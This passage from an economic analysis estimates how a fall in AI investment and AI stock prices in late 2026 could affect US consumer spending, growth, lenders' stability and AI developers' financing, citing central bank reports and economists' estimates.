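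Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics expects a 10% cut in spending in 2028. At the current level of spending, that would be $84 billion, of which about $21 billion, or less than 0.1% of US GDP, would have gone to American producers. Capital Economics adds that a cut would reach the job market slowly, because data center projects take years to finish and technology companies employ fairly few people. The firm assumes that demand for AI services stays strong.

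The rest of American investment was weak, however. Excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers, private investment had fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on new factories was down 22% in a year. Lower interest rates might revive some of this investment after an AI slowdown, but no other boom was under way to replace the one in AI.

### How much less would households spend?

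People who own shares tend to spend less when prices fall. Economists call this the wealth effect and measure it in cents of yearly spending per dollar of wealth. At three cents, a $3 trillion loss lowers annual spending by $90 billion:

$3 trillion × 0.03 = $90 billion

The loss has to last, since few people change their habits over a fall that reverses within weeks.

Economists at the Federal Reserve estimated that, as of 2019, consumer spending changed by 2.6 cents for each dollar change in stock wealth. *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (Econbrowser, 2026) applies that figure to the roughly $3 trillion that shareholders lost in the first week of November. Spending would fall by about $80 billion, a small fraction of the $22.5 trillion that consumers spend each year. *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026), by two economists at the French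 central bank, finds a similar effect using a different method. *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) uses the conventional three cents but reports that Furman now thinks the effect is only about one cent.

| Estimate | Cents per dollar | Spending lost after a $3 trillion fall | Share of consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, for the years since the pandemic | 1 | $30 billion | 0.1% |
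| Federal Reserve economists, for 2019 | 2.6 | $78 billion | 0.3% |
| Bigot and Espic, from data for 1990–2019 | 2.7 | $81 billion | 0.4% |
| Baker's conventional figure | 3 | $90 billion | 0.4% |

The two middle estimates rest on evidence from before the pandemic, so they can't rule out Furman's view that the effect has since shrunk. He points out that consumer spending is not an especially large share of GDP, though it should be if soaring share prices had made people spend freely. Baker suspects that people did spend more, but on homes. Official statistics count buying a home as investment, while the buyers may think of the purchase, the mortgage payments and the property tax as spending. If Baker is right, some of the damage from a crash would show up in the housing market.

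The Federal Reserve economists estimate that each extra dollar of wealth added 3.4 cents to spending in 2000 and adds less now. They attribute the decline to the growing concentration of wealth, because rich households spend a smaller part of any gain. But households now have much more wealth, and shares make up 31% of their net worth, compared with 26% in 2000. This probably helps explain why *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) finds that total spending has become more sensitive to share prices.

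The economy could slow even if share prices only stopped rising, because consumer spending would lose a source of growth. Bigot and Espic estimate that rising wealth produced about half of the 2.1% growth in US consumer spending in 2025. On 4 December the S&P 500 was still more than 6% above its level at the start of the year, so most long-term shareholders had lost only part of their gains. Spending is therefore more likely to grow more slowly than to fall.

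### What it would take to cause a recession

In Furman's model, if the data center boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Ben Emons estimates the loss of growth from tighter financial conditions at 0.5 to 0.9 points over four quarters.

The economist Menzie Chinn also expects growth to stay positive. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), he notes that consumer spending had grown 2.5% over the year to September, so it could keep growing even if the loss of stock wealth slowed it modestly. He also notes that falling imports would offset much of the lost investment. He adds that a disorderly fall in markets would make people and companies more uncertain, and that these calculations leave out the resulting drop in spending.

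Baker considers a much worse scenario, in which the stock market falls 30% and wipes out $24 trillion of wealth. If households cut their annual spending by three cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $720 billion a year less, a little over 2% of GDP. With AI investment collapsing as well, a recession would be almost certain. At one cent per dollar, the drop in spending would be $240 billion, or about 0.7% of GDP. The disagreement over how much households cut back therefore matters little for the fall that had happened by early December but a great deal for a crash. The S&P 500 would have to fall another 25% from its 4 December close to be 30% below its record.

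*The Wall Street Journal* reported that many people were gloomier than Furman or Chinn and believed a large contraction in AI investment could "cripple economic growth" even without a market crash, according to Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026). The import figures make it hard to accept that a fall in investment alone could do this. It is more plausible if lenders also get into trouble, but that is the case in which Furman's estimate is least reliable. Furman warns in *What If?* that FRB/US handles the financial system poorly and tends to produce small responses.

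The estimate also assumes that the Federal Reserve follows its usual rule and cuts interest rates when the economy weakens. With inflation well above its target and another rate increase expected in December, the Fed might be slower to cut them than in past downturns.

### Central banks worried more about other lenders than about banks

A lender that loses money on AI may have to lend less to everyone else. To get a sense of scale, start with the $1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt for advanced computing that was outstanding in October, a Federal Reserve estimate reported by the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of it and lenders recovered 40% of that money, the loss would be:

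$1.1 trillion × 0.10 × 0.60 = $66 billion

That loss would be painful, but the world's lenders could absorb it if they shared it widely. A default rate of 10% is also a pessimistic assumption, because technology companies with investment-grade ratings had issued most of the debt. But the calculation leaves out private loans, which are difficult to count, and about $3 trillion of future leases and guarantees. The Federal Reserve warned that companies could have much more at risk in a downturn than their balance sheets show, according to 凤凰网.

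The Federal Reserve said in its semiannual financial stability report, published on 13 November, that banks were sound and their capital was near record levels. (A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.) Five days later, the European Central Bank (ECB) said that euro area banks were well placed to absorb shocks but that some other financial companies were more vulnerable, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026).

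The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was less comfortable about banks. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes a test of how banks would cope with a hypothetical severe downturn. Banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The IMF still judged the global banking system resilient overall.

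Insurers and pension funds have put more of their money into investments that are hard to sell quickly, and more of them use the same asset managers, so many could try to sell at once. The Federal Reserve also found that leverage among life insurers was historically high. Many private lenders' funds have promised companies credit on demand. In a crisis, borrowers would draw on that credit at the same time, leaving less for companies that need new loans. By autumn, investors were already withdrawing more from some of these funds than they put in, and managers were limiting withdrawals.

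The IMF also examined 14 circular deals, in which AI companies finance their customers. Since 2023 these deals have involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that promises to buy its chips, and the developer then fails, the chipmaker loses both the investment and the sales, and its lenders are less safe than they thought. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that such deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

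The IMF published its assessment on 13 October, before most of the selling. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) came out on 26 November, six days after the market's low, so it is better evidence of the fall's effects. It found that weaknesses in the financial system had made some market moves larger, but that little trouble had spread from one market to another. It nevertheless warned that "complex, circular and opaque" financing was tying the world's lenders more closely together.

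Official figures for AI borrowing vary with which borrowers and bonds they count. The Bank of England expected hyperscalers' AI bonds to make up around 8% of the year's investment-grade corporate bond sales, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Federal Reserve's figure is about 31%, but it includes more kinds of borrower and leaves out bonds sold by banks and other financial companies.

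### What dearer capital costs an AI developer

AI developers need outside funding on a scale few industries have required. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, two thirds of it for computing equipment. He projects $10.3 trillion of US investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. To reach that average, spending would have to rise well above its current level.

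If the owner of a one-gigawatt campus borrows 80% of its cost, or about $33 billion, each extra percentage point of interest adds about $330 million a year. That is tolerable because it is small compared with the roughly $5.5 billion of value the equipment loses each year if it lasts five years. But the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose by more than five points between June and October. A similar increase on the whole loan would add about $1.7 billion a year, nearly a third of the equipment's yearly loss of value.

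Few projects would pay that much, since lenders were still discussing far lower rates on loans backed by contracts with creditworthy customers. The greater danger is that weak borrowers can't get loans at all and don't build. Developers that rent computing power then have to pay more for what is available, train fewer models or limit how much their customers can use.

### Which deals stalled and which went ahead

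By early December, the clearest effects were on fundraising. One delay in the table had other causes, but it is included because it is easy to mistake for a result of the selloff.

| Deal or project | Position by early December | Was money the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's $20 billion funding round | Unfinished, even after OpenAI reduced the amount and the valuation | Yes |
| Share offerings by several AI and data center companies | Delayed or withdrawn in early October | Probably |
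| A high-yield bond from Nebius | Dropped in October; Nebius took a $3.5 billion secured loan instead | Probably |
| Unsecured bonds from CoreWeave | None planned through 2027 at current yields | Yes |
| IREN's target of $4 billion in annualized AI revenue | Moved from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027 | No; a customer's design changes and the timing of supplies |
| Anthropic's IPO | Went ahead in November, raising $81.3 billion | |
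| Bonds from five hyperscalers | Went ahead; $67 billion in about a week | |

OpenAI's difficulty can't be due only to a bad market, since Anthropic raised about four times as much in the worst week of the correction. Investors were probably reacting mainly to OpenAI's stalled sales and heavy losses. The canceled share offerings are also weak evidence of damage from the fall, because they came at its beginning and may have helped to start it.

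The fall had a more direct effect on Nebius and CoreWeave, which had to rely on secured loans. Each loan leaves a company with fewer assets to pledge for the next one, which limits how much it can borrow this way.

None of these cases involved a canceled data center, and a shortage of money would take time to cause many cancellations. Companies had already paid for much of what will open in 2027, and OpenAI reportedly had enough cash for nearly three years at its 2026 rate of spending. Projects still looking for loans are more likely to be canceled, and some of them may also fail to get permits, regardless of share prices.

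If neoclouds build less, some AI developers will be hurt more than others. Google owns most of its data centers and can borrow cheaply to build more. OpenAI and Anthropic would be competing for a smaller supply of rented computing power, though Anthropic now has the money from its IPO to spend on it.
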